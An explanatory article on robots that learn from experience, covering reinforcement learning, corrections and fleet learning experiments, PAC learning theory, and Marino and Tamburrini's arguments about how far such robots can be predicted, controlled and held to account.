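# Robots that learn from experience: prediction, control, responsibility, and why they were called a distant concern

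## What a learning robot is and what questions it raises

A learning robot changes its behaviour in response to data from its own experience. A robot that grips wine glasses more gently after breaking several is a learning robot, but a welding arm that repeats the same movement for ten years is not. Philosophers and engineers have written about learning robots since at least the early 2000s, largely because a robot working in somebody's kitchen may no longer behave like the one its maker tested. This makes its behaviour harder to foresee and control, and complicates the question of who should be held responsible if it injures someone.

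### Robots and policies

*Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". The word "actuated" excludes pure software. A robot has motors, grippers or wheels that exert force on the world, and usually sensors that respond to its surroundings. It need not look human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* counts autonomous cars and planes as robots and says that humanoid robots are a minuscule share of the total. ISO adds in a note that a robot includes its control system, so changing the software changes the robot, even if the hardware stays the same.

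A robot's policy is the rule in its control system that turns what it senses into what it does. A programmer can write a policy by hand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* (Vallor and Bekey, 2017) gives the example of a car instructed to switch on its right-hand signal 75 metres before a right turn. A policy can also be a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In a self-driving car, the inputs are numbers describing the road, the light, the speed and the destination, and the outputs are numbers that set the accelerator and the steering wheel. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs suit the inputs.

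Vallor and Bekey describe learning as a process in which repeated exposure to an environment changes how competently a system behaves there, with changes that last for some time. This persistence separates learning from mere reaction. A robot that steers round a chair has not learned anything by doing so, since the same policy would have steered it round the chair yesterday. If the policy is a function π that gives the robot's action π(s) in situation s, then the robot has learned when what happens between today and tomorrow changes π(s) for at least some s.

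The line between robots that learn and robots that don't is not always sharp. A robot vacuum cleaner may store a map of the flat on its first run and clean faster on its second, even though its policy, the rule that turns the map and sensor readings into movement, hasn't changed since it left the factory. Under Vallor and Bekey's broad description, storing the map is already a kind of learning. It causes comparatively little trouble because the maker can test in advance how the robot handles all sorts of maps, but cases in which the policy itself changes are harder.

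### Three arrangements in one kitchen

Imagine a household robot that clears the table and loads the dishwasher. Its policy is a neural network that the maker trained on recordings and trials from a few hundred kitchens. On its first evening with the family that bought it, the robot breaks one of their old glasses, which have very thin stems, a kind that none of those kitchens contained.

If the robot has a **fixed policy**, the maker finished training it before the sale, and nothing that happens in the family's kitchen will change the policy. The robot's movements still vary with what its cameras show. But given the same glass in the same position, it will grip the stem the same way, and it will keep breaking glasses for as long as the family has it wash them. The maker tested this exact policy, but never on these glasses.

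Under **retraining between releases**, the robot sends a recording of the accident to the maker. The maker pools it with recordings from thousands of other homes, trains a new policy, tests it and sends it out as an update. After the update, the family's robot handles thin stems well. It may also stack the plates in a new way that nobody in the house asked for, because the new training changed that too. Experience in the home has altered the robot, but only after the company tested and numbered the new version and a person decided to release it.

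**Learning in use** happens without the company's involvement. The robot changes its own policy while it works, perhaps after each breakage or whenever someone in the family takes hold of its arm and shows it a better grip. It may stop breaking glasses within a week. After a year, though, its policy is unique to that kitchen, shaped by one family's crockery, corrections and bad habits, and the maker has never tested it. By then, two robots that left the factory on the same day may treat a thin glass, or a toddler's hand on the rack, quite differently.

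From here on, "learning robot" covers both retraining between releases and learning in use, because in both cases the robot's own experience changes its behaviour. A product could combine the two. For example, its maker might hold the gripping policy fixed but let the robot learn where the family keeps its mugs.

A robot trained by machine learning need not go on learning after it is sold. Its maker decides whether the policy it learned in training stays fixed or keeps changing. Much of the literature conflates being trained with continuing to learn. Fisher, List and colleagues, in *Ethics and Trust*, the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, define "truly autonomous" partly as "learning from interactions", which would exclude every robot that acts on its own with a fixed policy. Vallor and Bekey are more careful. In their account, a car's network trains first in simulation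 and then in controlled field tests, and some fine-tuning might follow "in the wild" only once the network seems reliable. They cite Tesla's Autopilot as an example, but it isn't clear from the example whether the car fine-tunes itself on the road or the company collects data and uses it to produce a new version. A company that retrains the network can test the result before any customer's car acts on it, whereas a car that adjusts itself acts on the change in traffic without that test.

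This confusion can lead to two mistakes. A reader who assumes that every robot with a neural network learns in use will worry that machines with fixed policies will drift away from their tested state. A reader who knows that a policy is fixed may conclude that the maker's tests have settled how the robot behaves, but this does not follow, as the example of the thin-stemmed glass shows. Some of the best-known arguments about learning robots also apply to fixed policies. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, an early paper on the subject, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) base much of their case on how little a good test result proves once training is complete, a doubt that applies equally to robots that never learn again.

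### Why designers want robots to learn

Most factory robots don't need to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical industrial robot as following a complete script, with minimal sensing and no learning. Companies were installing around 500,000 of these robots a year, according to a 2019 count. The script works because engineers arrange the factory so that each part arrives in the same place and orientation, and a fence keeps people out of reach.

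Homes, hospital wards and streets are unpredictable. Marino and Tamburrini expected robots to work alongside people in places designed for human activities, and thought the robots would probably have to learn general rules of behaviour from experience because these surroundings vary so much. Vallor and Bekey similarly argue that real-world contingencies are often too numerous, ambiguous or unpredictable for hand-written rules alone to manage. Rules for loading a dishwasher, for example, would have to cover cups that have a spoon in them, are still half full, belong to the neighbours or are in a child's hand. People are the largest source of variety. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* argues that a robot that cares for people or teaches them cannot rely on prior programming alone, because human behaviour is too complex and changeable.

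Keeping robots and people apart does not fully prevent accidents, even in industry. In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) point to a significant number of accidents with robots in factories and plants. In a home, separation would prevent a robot from doing jobs that require touch, such as helping an old man out of bed. Santoro and colleagues also mention an "unsociable" robot, which keeps clear of people without a fence. They observe that its overall rule is easy to state, but that to follow it the robot must react in real time and plan its movements in a space of very many possible positions. The known solutions usually become much less reliable in crowded surroundings, such as a family kitchen at dinnertime.

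Variety among homes is a good reason to train a policy on a great deal of experience, but a weaker reason to have the robot learn in use. A fixed policy trained in enough kitchens might manage the next one, and where it failed, the maker could collect the failures and retrain it. A designer needs another reason to prefer learning in use. The household may differ from all the others in a way that matters, for example because a resident has an unusual tremor and reaches for things unsteadily, or it may change faster than updates arrive. How often such reasons hold is an empirical question that depends on how well training in other people's homes carries over to a new one.

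Doing without learning machines usually carries risks too. Vallor and Bekey stress this for driving and medicine, where human error already does serious harm and a trained machine might do less. For a dishwasher, the stakes are low enough that the family could reasonably decide either way.

### Prediction, control and responsibility

A buyer would like the manual to guarantee how the robot will behave under normal conditions. Marino and Tamburrini doubt that the makers of learning robots can honestly give that guarantee, since they may be unable to predict exactly what the robot will do where it is used. This problem of prediction arises even when the robot's policy is fixed. Learning during use makes it worse, because the policy that needs predicting does not yet exist when the robot leaves the factory.

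The problem of control is how people can limit, correct or stop a robot whose policy keeps changing and which may act faster than anyone can step in. This is difficult partly because learning robots improve by making mistakes, and a robot at work makes them around people. Vallor and Bekey ask whether a robot medic, well trained in simulation, should be free to fine-tune its network on real earthquake victims, and whether it is ethical to make road users the unwitting test subjects of a driverless car. The danger also depends on the robot's body, and they contrast a security robot in a shopping mall, which may bruise a toddler's foot, with a two-ton self-learning vehicle at highway speed.

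When a learning robot causes damage, its programmer, manufacturer and owner can each claim, with some truth, that they did not foresee it. The problem of responsibility is deciding who should then answer for the damage. If the robot keeps learning while in use, the owner's position is strange, because the owner's habits and corrections have helped to train it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such cases open a "responsibility gap", in which somebody should answer for the harm but it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible. Marino and Tamburrini wrote partly to deny that this gap exists.

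### The ETHICBOTS project

ETHICBOTS, a project that the European Union funded under its Sixth Framework Programme for research, was an early attempt to treat these problems together. The name stands for "Emerging Technoethics of Human Interaction with Communication, Bionic and Robotic Systems". The project ran from 2005 to 2008, according to *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011), a survey by a philosopher who took part. Its coordinator was based in Naples, where Tamburrini taught.

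CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds, lists the disciplines involved in ETHICBOTS as artificial intelligence, robotics, anthropology, moral philosophy, philosophy of science, psychology and cognitive science. The project studied the integration of people with software agents, with autonomous robots that share human surroundings, and with bionic devices inside the body. Learning robots in homes belong to the second group. The ethical issues listed included the autonomy and accountability of artificial systems, possibly unintended uses in war, and the emotional bonds that people form with machines. ETHICBOTS was meant to provide European and national institutions with monitoring and warnings, but its founders also wanted to shift attention from limiting research to encouraging and guiding it.

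*ETHICBOTS* (Tamburrini, 2005) set out a plan to survey emerging technologies and then pick case studies from them for ethical analysis. *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008), the project's fifth deliverable, presented the cases, including one on learning robots.

That case study closely resembles an article in the journal *AI & Society* by Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, who acknowledge funding from the same EU contract. Santoro and colleagues begin with what they call epistemic risk, the risk that what the robot has learned is wrong, whether or not the error does any harm. A robot learns successfully only if various background assumptions hold, and those assumptions are conjectures. From this they derive limits on how far people can predict and control learning robots around humans, then discuss responsibility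 for damage in light of those limits. They end by outlining research that might help people anticipate and cope with a robot's harmful errors.

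## How robots learn from their own experience

A robot learns from experience in a loop. It senses its surroundings, acts, and records what it sensed and did. Then a person, a timer or another program scores the result. A training procedure uses the score to update the policy, so that the robot acts differently in similar situations. The update may happen immediately, or much later on the maker's computers when the policy is retrained between releases. Current methods differ mostly in where the score comes from and what the update changes.

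### Two routes for a cup

Suppose a robot in a nursery carries cups from the kitchen to the dining room. It can take route A, past the play area, or route B, down a back corridor. For each route, the robot stores a number, Q, which is its estimate of the reward for going that way. The designer defined the reward in advance as minus the number of seconds the trip takes, so a faster trip earns a higher reward. The robot normally takes the route with the higher Q. At first, Q is −35 for A and −30 for B, so the robot takes B.

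If the robot always took the route with the better estimate, it would never find out that its estimate of the other was wrong. Designers therefore add some exploration, for example by having the robot pick a route at random on one trip in twenty. One morning it tries A and arrives in 20 seconds. It then applies the simplest update rule in reinforcement learning:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the robot just received, and r − Q is the difference between that reward and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that difference is added to the estimate. With α = 0.5, the new value of A is −35 + 0.5 × (−20 + 35) = −27.5. This is higher than −30, so the robot now prefers route A and goes past the play area.

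Nobody programmed that choice. The programmer wrote a reward and an update rule, neither of which mentions a play area, and the reward includes nothing about children. If a toddler blocks the robot for half a minute, the delay lowers the value of route A, but a near miss at full speed has no effect on it.

The value of α and the order of the trips also affect which corridor the robot chooses. With α = 0.1, the same fast trip would have raised A only to −33.5, and the robot would have stayed with B. Now suppose α is 0.5 and the robot tries A twice, once in 20 seconds and once in 40. If the fast trip comes first, A ends at −33.75 and the robot goes back to B. If the slow trip comes first, A ends at −28.75 and the robot adopts it. Two identical robots could therefore end up using different corridors because they made the same two trips in a different order.

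### From one number to a neural network

Emptying a dishwasher takes thousands of small movements, and often the robot is scored only at the end, on whether the job succeeded. The training procedure has to determine which movements contributed to the result. A common solution is a second neural network, the value function, which estimates from the current situation how much reward is still to come.

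Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, train robots with a reward much like the cup robot's. Each time step costs one point, success at the end costs nothing more, and failure brings a large penalty. For attempts that succeed, their value function learns to predict minus the number of steps remaining. Say it estimates that a robot folding a shirt has 400 steps to go, and 50 steps later it estimates 330. The robot spent 50 steps and got 70 steps closer to the end. The difference is the advantage of what it did:

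advantage = (reward collected meanwhile) + (later value) − (earlier value) = −50 − 330 + 400 = +20

If the robot had dropped the shirt, so that the later estimate was 420 steps, the advantage would have been −70. The procedure can treat the first stretch of movement as better than expected and the second as worse, although nobody scored them separately.

When the cup robot changed its estimate for A, its estimate for B stayed the same. But updating a neural network for one situation can also change its output in others, because the same weights help produce its output in all of them. Training on dropped shirts may therefore change how the robot handles towels, for better or worse. Part of the problem of prediction is working out what anyone can guarantee about the result.

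### Demonstrations and corrections

Most robots that learn begin with imitation. A person operates the robot by remote control, and training adjusts the network until its outputs resemble what the person did in each recorded situation. This method requires no reward. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of large robot policies, several systems have adapted to a new task with about 50 demonstrations.

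A well-known weakness of imitation is that errors compound. A small error puts the robot in a situation slightly different from any the person demonstrated, where it makes a larger error, and so on. The robot's own actions cause this distribution shift. More demonstrations may not help much, because skilled people rarely get into the positions from which the robot needs to recover.

In a human-correction method called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot run its own policy and takes over when it is about to fail. The robot then trains on the recording of the takeover. The robot's own experience matters because its mistakes determine which situations the person demonstrates.

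*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, compared two ways to improve a policy that succeeded on about 57% of attempts. Adding 80 hours of new demonstrations raised the success rate to 61%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it to 80%. The comparison slightly favours practice, because several robots practised at once during those three hours. But even if all ten robots in the project had taken part, the total would have been only 30 robot-hours.

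Training on a correction changes the network's weights. The person who made the correction knows what they showed the robot, but can't see what else the training changed. The method also depends on that person's attention and skill. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to improve qualities such as overall speed.

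*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of robots that pool their data, found that practice with corrections on a single robot, which is all most households would have, could leave the policy worse than demonstrations alone. The researchers suggest that the network may have fitted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. They tested the policies on other robots, so the result does not show that practice made the original robot worse in its own surroundings. A family that only wants its robot to work in its own kitchen might not mind such narrow learning unless they move to a new home.

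### Reinforcement learning on real hardware

Reinforcement learning uses the robot's own attempts to shift its policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. In principle, the robot can become faster or more reliable than the people who first taught it. But a physical robot can't practise faster than real time, and somebody usually has to put the objects back after each attempt.

In the DayDreamer experiments of 2022, a four-legged robot learned to stand up and walk in about an hour. HIL-SERL, a method from 2024, combined reinforcement learning with demonstrations and human interventions. *SOP* reports that HIL-SERL reached expert-level performance on complex tasks, but used one robot and needed separate training for each task.

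Newer policies are often vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "make me an espresso", and produce movements. Retraining such a network on the spot is slow and may damage abilities it already has. *RL Token* (2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a method that avoids this by leaving the large network unchanged. *Learning from Fleet Experience* later tested, on a single robot, a version in which a small added network learns to adjust the movements the large one produces. The robot had to plug a charger into a power strip, unplug the cable from a phone and put the phone in its place. Its success rate rose from 60% to 76% with practice that included human corrections.

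Anyone who keeps a copy of the small network can remove it and restore the robot's old behaviour. But an engineer cannot tell from the network's weights which movements it will adjust or when, and has to run the robot and watch it to find out.

Exploration is a weak point. Amin and colleagues call their own exploration method naïve, because the robot mostly does what already seems best and relies on some randomness in its policy and on human interventions to discover anything new. They think this is reasonable if the starting policy already acts sensibly. A robot whose policy never comes near a successful grasp gets no reward to learn from, but bolder exploration makes the robot harder for people nearby to predict. The survey recommends using reinforcement learning from deployment only when the robot can safely make many attempts on its own.

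### Retraining on successes and failures

Physical Intelligence's post *π\*0.6* (2025) compares training a robot to learning to assemble boxes. A teacher shows you the technique and corrects your mistakes, and then you have to practise. The company's method, Recap, retrains a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts.

Each round has three stages:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct it.
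2. The engineers train the value function on all the data collected so far for that task.
3. They retrain the policy on the same data, with a short text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative.

When the robot goes back to work, its policy receives the "positive" label every time. Training paired good and bad actions with different labels, so the positive label steers the policy towards the good ones. The method can therefore use failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them. Amin and colleagues label every human correction as positive, assuming that the experts always corrected well.

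To make each new policy, the engineers go back to the general model that existed before the robot practised this task and retrain it on the enlarged dataset, rather than building on the previous policy. They found that this helped to prevent drift over several rounds. Because each version is retrained from the general model rather than corrected from the old one, tests of the old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

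Amin and colleagues tried the method on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes. For T-shirts and shorts, they collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without human corrections. Success passed 90% after the first round, and by the end the robots were folding about 50% more items per hour than before practice. Box assembly took more data, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Boxes finished per hour fell after the first round, so a maker that released every new version immediately would have released a slower one. After the second round, the rate rose to twice the starting level.

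Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding a wider variety of laundry. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. They succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. These rates depend on time limits, such as 200 seconds for a double espresso, and most failures in the box task happened because the robot ran out of time.

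A smaller experiment shows how much the definition of success affects what a robot learns. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the original policy often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. It learned where the collar should go because the researchers had included that in the score. A household robot scored only on how clean the plates are would get no comparable training signal for keeping its elbow away from a child's face.

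Amin and colleagues presented the work at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. Other groups have obtained more modest results with their own versions of Recap. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy's score on a phone-packing task fell from 79% to 75% after one round of Recap. These results suggest that the gains depend on details of the task and the training. They don't refute the original results, because these groups were promoting rival methods and had adapted Recap to their own experiments.

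Recap works in batches, so it suits retraining between releases. The company can see which scores rose or fell, but only on the tasks it tests. The owner sees only that the robot folds differently and perhaps a version number.

Physical Intelligence also describes a commercial use of experience from working robots. It added data from a partner, Weave, to the general training of a laundry policy and compared the result with a policy trained without it. Repeated missed grasps fell by 42% per load, and human interventions by 50%. The companies measured this themselves and have an obvious interest in the result, but the example is still useful because the data went into general training rather than a narrow adjustment for one machine.

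### Learning as a fleet

One robot may need months to encounter a rare problem that a hundred robots would encounter in a day. In fleet learning, many robots send their recordings to a central computer, which uses them to train one shared policy and sends it to every robot in the fleet, including those that contributed no recordings.

In *SOP*, ten robots practised shelf restocking, laundry folding and box assembly for three hours while people corrected them. A central computer continuously trained the policy and sent the robots new weights, which usually arrived within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot switched to the new weights at a safe point, such as between attempts, so the policy did not change halfway through folding a shirt. Success rates reached 94% to 98% on the three kinds of task. Using more robots also sped up learning. In a separate test on restocking alone, one robot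 took 174 minutes to reach 80% success, while four robots took 72.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning across a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. The eight tasks included restocking a freezer, brewing tea and mixing a cocktail, and people could take over when an attempt needed correcting. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, the average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations.

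Part of that gain came before the robots started work, when the researchers applied reinforcement learning to older recordings, including failed attempts and sessions in which people deliberately explored what could go wrong. This brought the score to 0.88, and the four hours of practice on the robots added the last 0.07. Practice made more difference on the long tasks, where it raised the score from 0.79 to 0.91. The scoring on those tasks is more generous than a simple success rate. Trained judges gave half a point for a step that had small flaws or needed one more try, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that 91% of the cocktails came out perfectly.

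The largest of these experiments, in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, involved up to 96 robots. They learned first from demonstrations, then from human corrections, and finally from their own attempts, with no further human examples. In the last stage, when an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the attempt ended and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then gives extra weight in training to what the successful robots did around those moments. For example, if one robot keeps jamming a charger into its box at an angle, it can learn from another that got the charger in straight.

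The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. The table gives the success rates before and after the robots learned from their own attempts.

| Task | Robots in training | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
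| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The phone-packing robots made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, which took less than a working day because so many robots were working at once. Afterwards they did better than people operating the same kind of robot by remote control, who succeeded on about 75% of attempts. Most people could pack a box by hand almost every time, though.

Human teaching accounted for most of the improvement over the whole experiment. Average success across the five tasks was 36% after demonstrations, 81% after corrections and 97% after the robots' own practice. Even during the practice stage, people had to label each attempt, reset the scene and watch for danger. A family might be willing to label attempts as successes or failures, but it will not unpack the same phone box a hundred times so that the robot can practise.

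More experience did not always help. With only eight robots, learning from their own attempts made the policy worse at both stool assembly and phone packing. The researchers think so small a fleet may not have produced enough varied successes to match its failures. With 16 robots, the success rate for phone packing rose from 79% to 87%. But when the researchers trained on randomly chosen successes instead of searching for relevant ones, it fell to 64%, below the original 79%. Sending the robots a new policy every 100 training steps instead of every 500 also lowered success, to 75%.

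These were controlled experiments, and the engineers could measure the damage and discard a bad policy. In continuous fleet learning, a new version may start moving robots before anyone has tested it. Wang and colleagues sent a new version to their robots every 50 training steps. This is learning in use rather than retraining between releases because, although the training takes place on a central computer, nobody decides to release each version. Engineers can log every version and watch the average success rate, but a person beside one of the robots sees only that it has started to reach for the cup differently, perhaps because of something that happened to another robot in another building.

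Robots that learn separately come to behave differently, but robots that share a policy stay alike, so any correction, good or bad, affects all of them. Wang and colleagues limited what could change by freezing the part of the network that interprets images and language and updating only the part that produces movements. They acknowledge that their training does not explicitly model safety. *SOP* leaves open how a fleet could keep learning new skills without losing old ones, although its laundry and box robots ran for more than 36 hours without getting worse.

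### Learning by remembering

A robot can also change its behaviour without changing its network. It stores a record of what happened and gives that record to the network along with its camera images. If s is the present situation and m is the memory, the action is π(s, m). The function π stays the same, but a different m can lead to a different action in the same situation.

Much robot memory is for keeping track of the current task. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a system that gives its models short-term and long-term memory so that they can carry out complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. A robot cleaning a kitchen, for example, needs to remember which cupboards it has already wiped. This helps it finish the job but does not necessarily make it better at wiping cupboards the next day.

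Researchers are also trying to use memory in place of further training. In-context reinforcement learning gives the network a history of earlier attempts and their rewards as part of its input. The network's original training included many such histories, from which it learned to choose better actions as the history grows. *VLRLA* (2026) applies this idea to vision-language-action models while they are in use. A robot using this method might try two ways of opening a stiff drawer, record that the second worked, and use that one from then on.

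The cup robot in the nursery can be described the same way. Its program always takes the route with the higher number, and only the two stored numbers change. So when a maker tells a buyer that a robot's network is fixed, the buyer still doesn't know whether its behaviour will change. That depends on what information the robot can store, how long it keeps that information, and how strongly the network responds to it. Testers will also find it much harder to anticipate a free-form record of a year in somebody's home than a vacuum cleaner's map.

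Memory has a practical advantage over learned weights if the robot keeps it as text, a map or a short list of results, because the owner may be able to read it and correct mistakes. For example, a robot that once found a drawer locked might record that the drawer does not open, and never try it again. The owner could fix that by deleting one line, but no one knows how to find and delete the same mistake among hundreds of millions of weights.

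## Why the behaviour of a learning robot is hard to predict

To predict what a learning robot will do, its maker has to assume that the future will resemble the experience the robot learned from, and the robot's data cannot prove that assumption. Marino and Tamburrini connect this difficulty to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies a conclusion about unobserved cases. David Hume raised the question in the eighteenth century, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

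Suppose the kitchen robot has practised on 500 wine glasses and now lifts all of them safely. Its network may have learned to grip below the bowl or at the narrowest point. On a wine glass, both rules lead the robot to grip the stem, so the 500 successes don't show which one it learned. On a full carafe, the first rule would lead it to grip the base and the second the neck.

A few carafes in the training data would settle that case, but countless other rules would still fit the data and give different answers in other cases. A learning method therefore has to favour some rules over others before it sees any data, a preference that engineers call its inductive bias. *Learning robots interacting with humans* points out that reinforcement learning also depends on assumptions, in this case about the environment. The cup robot, for example, relied on past trip times to predict future ones.

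Engineers usually test a learning robot by holding back some examples during training and checking whether it does as well on those as on the ones it trained with. Marino and Tamburrini accept that a good result is evidence of how the robot will behave, but only if the training and test examples are representative of what it will meet. Engineers could collect more examples to check that, but then they would have to assume that the new ones were representative. Marino and Tamburrini conclude that this assumption is about as hard to justify as the inductive conclusions of scientists and other human learners.

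The comparison with scientists also limits the argument. People rely on bridges even though engineers haven't solved Hume's problem of induction. The argument shows that no forecast about a learning robot is certain, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are poor, or worse than those for other machines. How good they are depends on how often their assumptions fail and what happens when they do.

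### How many examples are enough

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. It shows how much a learner can conclude from a limited number of examples if certain assumptions hold. Suppose a robot has to choose a rule from a finite set H that contains a correct one. It sees m examples with the right answers and picks any rule that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule will have an error rate of at most ε if

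m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of rules in the set and ln is the natural logarithm. The designer chooses ε, the error rate to tolerate, and δ, the acceptable risk that an unlucky set of examples makes a worse rule look good.

The proof starts with a single bad rule, meaning one with an error rate above ε. It gives the right answer on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and on all of m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

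Suppose the robot is learning which objects may go in the dishwasher, and twenty yes-or-no settings define each possible rule. There are then 2^20 rules, or about a million. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the formula gives 1,847 examples, which a patient person could collect. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 examples, but reducing the tolerated error rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the total to about 185,000.

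The formula is of little use for a large neural network. If a network has 100 million weights and stores each in 16 bits, the set contains 2^1,600,000,000 possible networks, and the formula gives about 111 billion as a sufficient number of examples. Networks often learn useful behaviour from far fewer, but the formula gives a maker with less data no guarantee.

Theorists can also measure the richness of a set of rules without counting them, by using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. This is the largest number of situations that the rules can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues used it to prove that a learner needs at least a certain number of examples in the worst case. For many sets of rules, their minimum is within a constant factor of the best possible. A cleverer learning method therefore can't avoid this minimum unless its designer knows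 something about the problem that narrows the choice of rules.

### What the PAC guarantee assumes

The calculation assumed that the set of rules contains a correct one. Marino and Tamburrini ask how anyone could check this for a system that learns to recognise tigers from photographs, since nobody can write down the correct rule for comparison. The correct rule for clearing a table without annoying the guests would be no easier to write down.

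The answers given with the examples also have to be right. Marino and Tamburrini consider this requirement unrealistic, and experience with robots that learn from human corrections supports their view, since even experts correct inconsistently. Theorists have developed methods that tolerate some wrong answers, but these require more examples and further assumptions about how the mistakes arise.

It is easy to overestimate how independent a robot's training examples are when it learns from video. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 1,847 of them in about a minute. If they all show the same glass on the same table, the robot can learn little more about other glasses from them than from a single picture.

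Finally, the examples and the robot's later work must come from the same unchanging mix of situations. A family kitchen soon changes, perhaps because the family buys new mugs, a grandparent moves in, or the baby learns to crawl. The theorem doesn't cover the error rate after such a change, however many examples the robot saw beforehand.

### A rule that is hard to learn

Marino and Tamburrini also argue that some simple-looking rules are not PAC-learnable. Their example is a rule made of two lists of conditions joined by "or". A dishwasher rule of this kind might be to load an object if it is ceramic and unpainted, or if it is plastic and heat-proof.

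The result comes from Pitt and Valiant's *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988). It uses a puzzle in which you colour each item in a set red or blue so that no group on a given list is all one colour. Pitt and Valiant showed how to turn any such puzzle into a set of examples that some two-list rule fits if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always learn two-list rules quickly would therefore solve these puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

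But this applies only to a learner that must give its answer as a two-list rule. In the same paper, Pitt and Valiant prove that the difficulty disappears if the learner may use a richer form. The dishwasher rule is equivalent to four conditions that must all hold:

- The object is ceramic or plastic.
- It is ceramic or heat-proof.
- It is unpainted or plastic.
- It is unpainted or heat-proof.

Twenty yes-or-no features allow only about 800 conditions of this "one or the other" kind. The learner starts with all of them and crosses out each one that a dishwasher-safe object violates. The remaining conditions form a rule that is quick to find and predicts accurately, even if nobody can rewrite it as two short lists.

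For two-list rules with twenty features, 4,855 examples are enough by the PAC formula when ε and δ are 0.01, but finding a rule of the required form may take too long. A neural network doesn't have to express its answer in that form, so we can learn little from this case about how predictable robots are.

Marino and Tamburrini's broader claim, that some sets of rules can't be learned efficiently, is still plausible. Pitt and Valiant mention a set built from functions that look random to any fast computer program. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as modern cryptography assumes, nobody can learn this set efficiently, whatever form the answer takes. The rules for loading a dishwasher are probably not this hard to learn.

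### Errors and harm

A 1% error rate allows an average of ten errors in 1,000 decisions. The PAC bound doesn't identify which decisions will be wrong. The robot might put ten plates in the wrong rack, or one of the errors might be dropping a bread knife beside a child. Marino and Tamburrini stress that even an unlikely error may be disastrous, and that you can't infer its consequences from its probability.

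The bound therefore limits epistemic risk, the risk that the robot has learned something wrong, but not practical risk, which also depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the robot will have the opportunity to make it. Two robots with the same error rate can differ greatly in practical risk, and a robot that makes more errors may be safer if it errs by stopping too often.

Pitt and Valiant offer a partial answer to this worry, which Marino and Tamburrini do not discuss. They define a kind of learning for cases where an error in one direction would be catastrophic, so the learned rule must never make that error. The crossing-out method can do this. Suppose the robot is learning when it is safe to swing its arm. It starts by requiring every possible condition, such as "no hand is near the rack", "the light is on" and "the radio is off". Each time it sees a safe swing,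 it crosses out the conditions that did not hold. If it sees a safe swing with the radio on, it no longer requires the radio to be off.

The robot never crosses out a necessary condition, because no safe swing violates it. The learned rule is therefore at least as strict as the correct one. If all the examples came from well-lit kitchens, the robot will stop needlessly in the dark, but it won't swing its arm into somebody's hand. This protection holds even when the mix of situations changes, as long as what makes a swing safe stays the same.

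The method still works only if a correct rule of this form exists and nobody labels a dangerous swing as safe. One wrong label could permanently remove a necessary condition from the rule. The robot also has to detect the hand reliably, which in practice probably requires a neural network that makes errors of its own.

### Overfitting and changed conditions

A learner overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Marino and Tamburrini define a rule as overfitting if some other available rule fits the training examples no better but does better overall. They cite an experiment on five tasks with noisy data, in which overfitting lowered the accuracy of decision trees (rules built from a series of questions) by 10% to 25% on most of the tasks.

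Engineers can overfit the test as well. Say they train twenty versions of a policy, each of which would succeed on 90% of attempts in the long run, and try each version 100 times. Through luck alone, the best version will probably score about 95% or 96%. If they release that version and advertise its score, customers will find that it fails more often than advertised. The engineers could get an unbiased estimate by testing the chosen version on new attempts, but each time they use the results to choose between versions, they need another fresh test.

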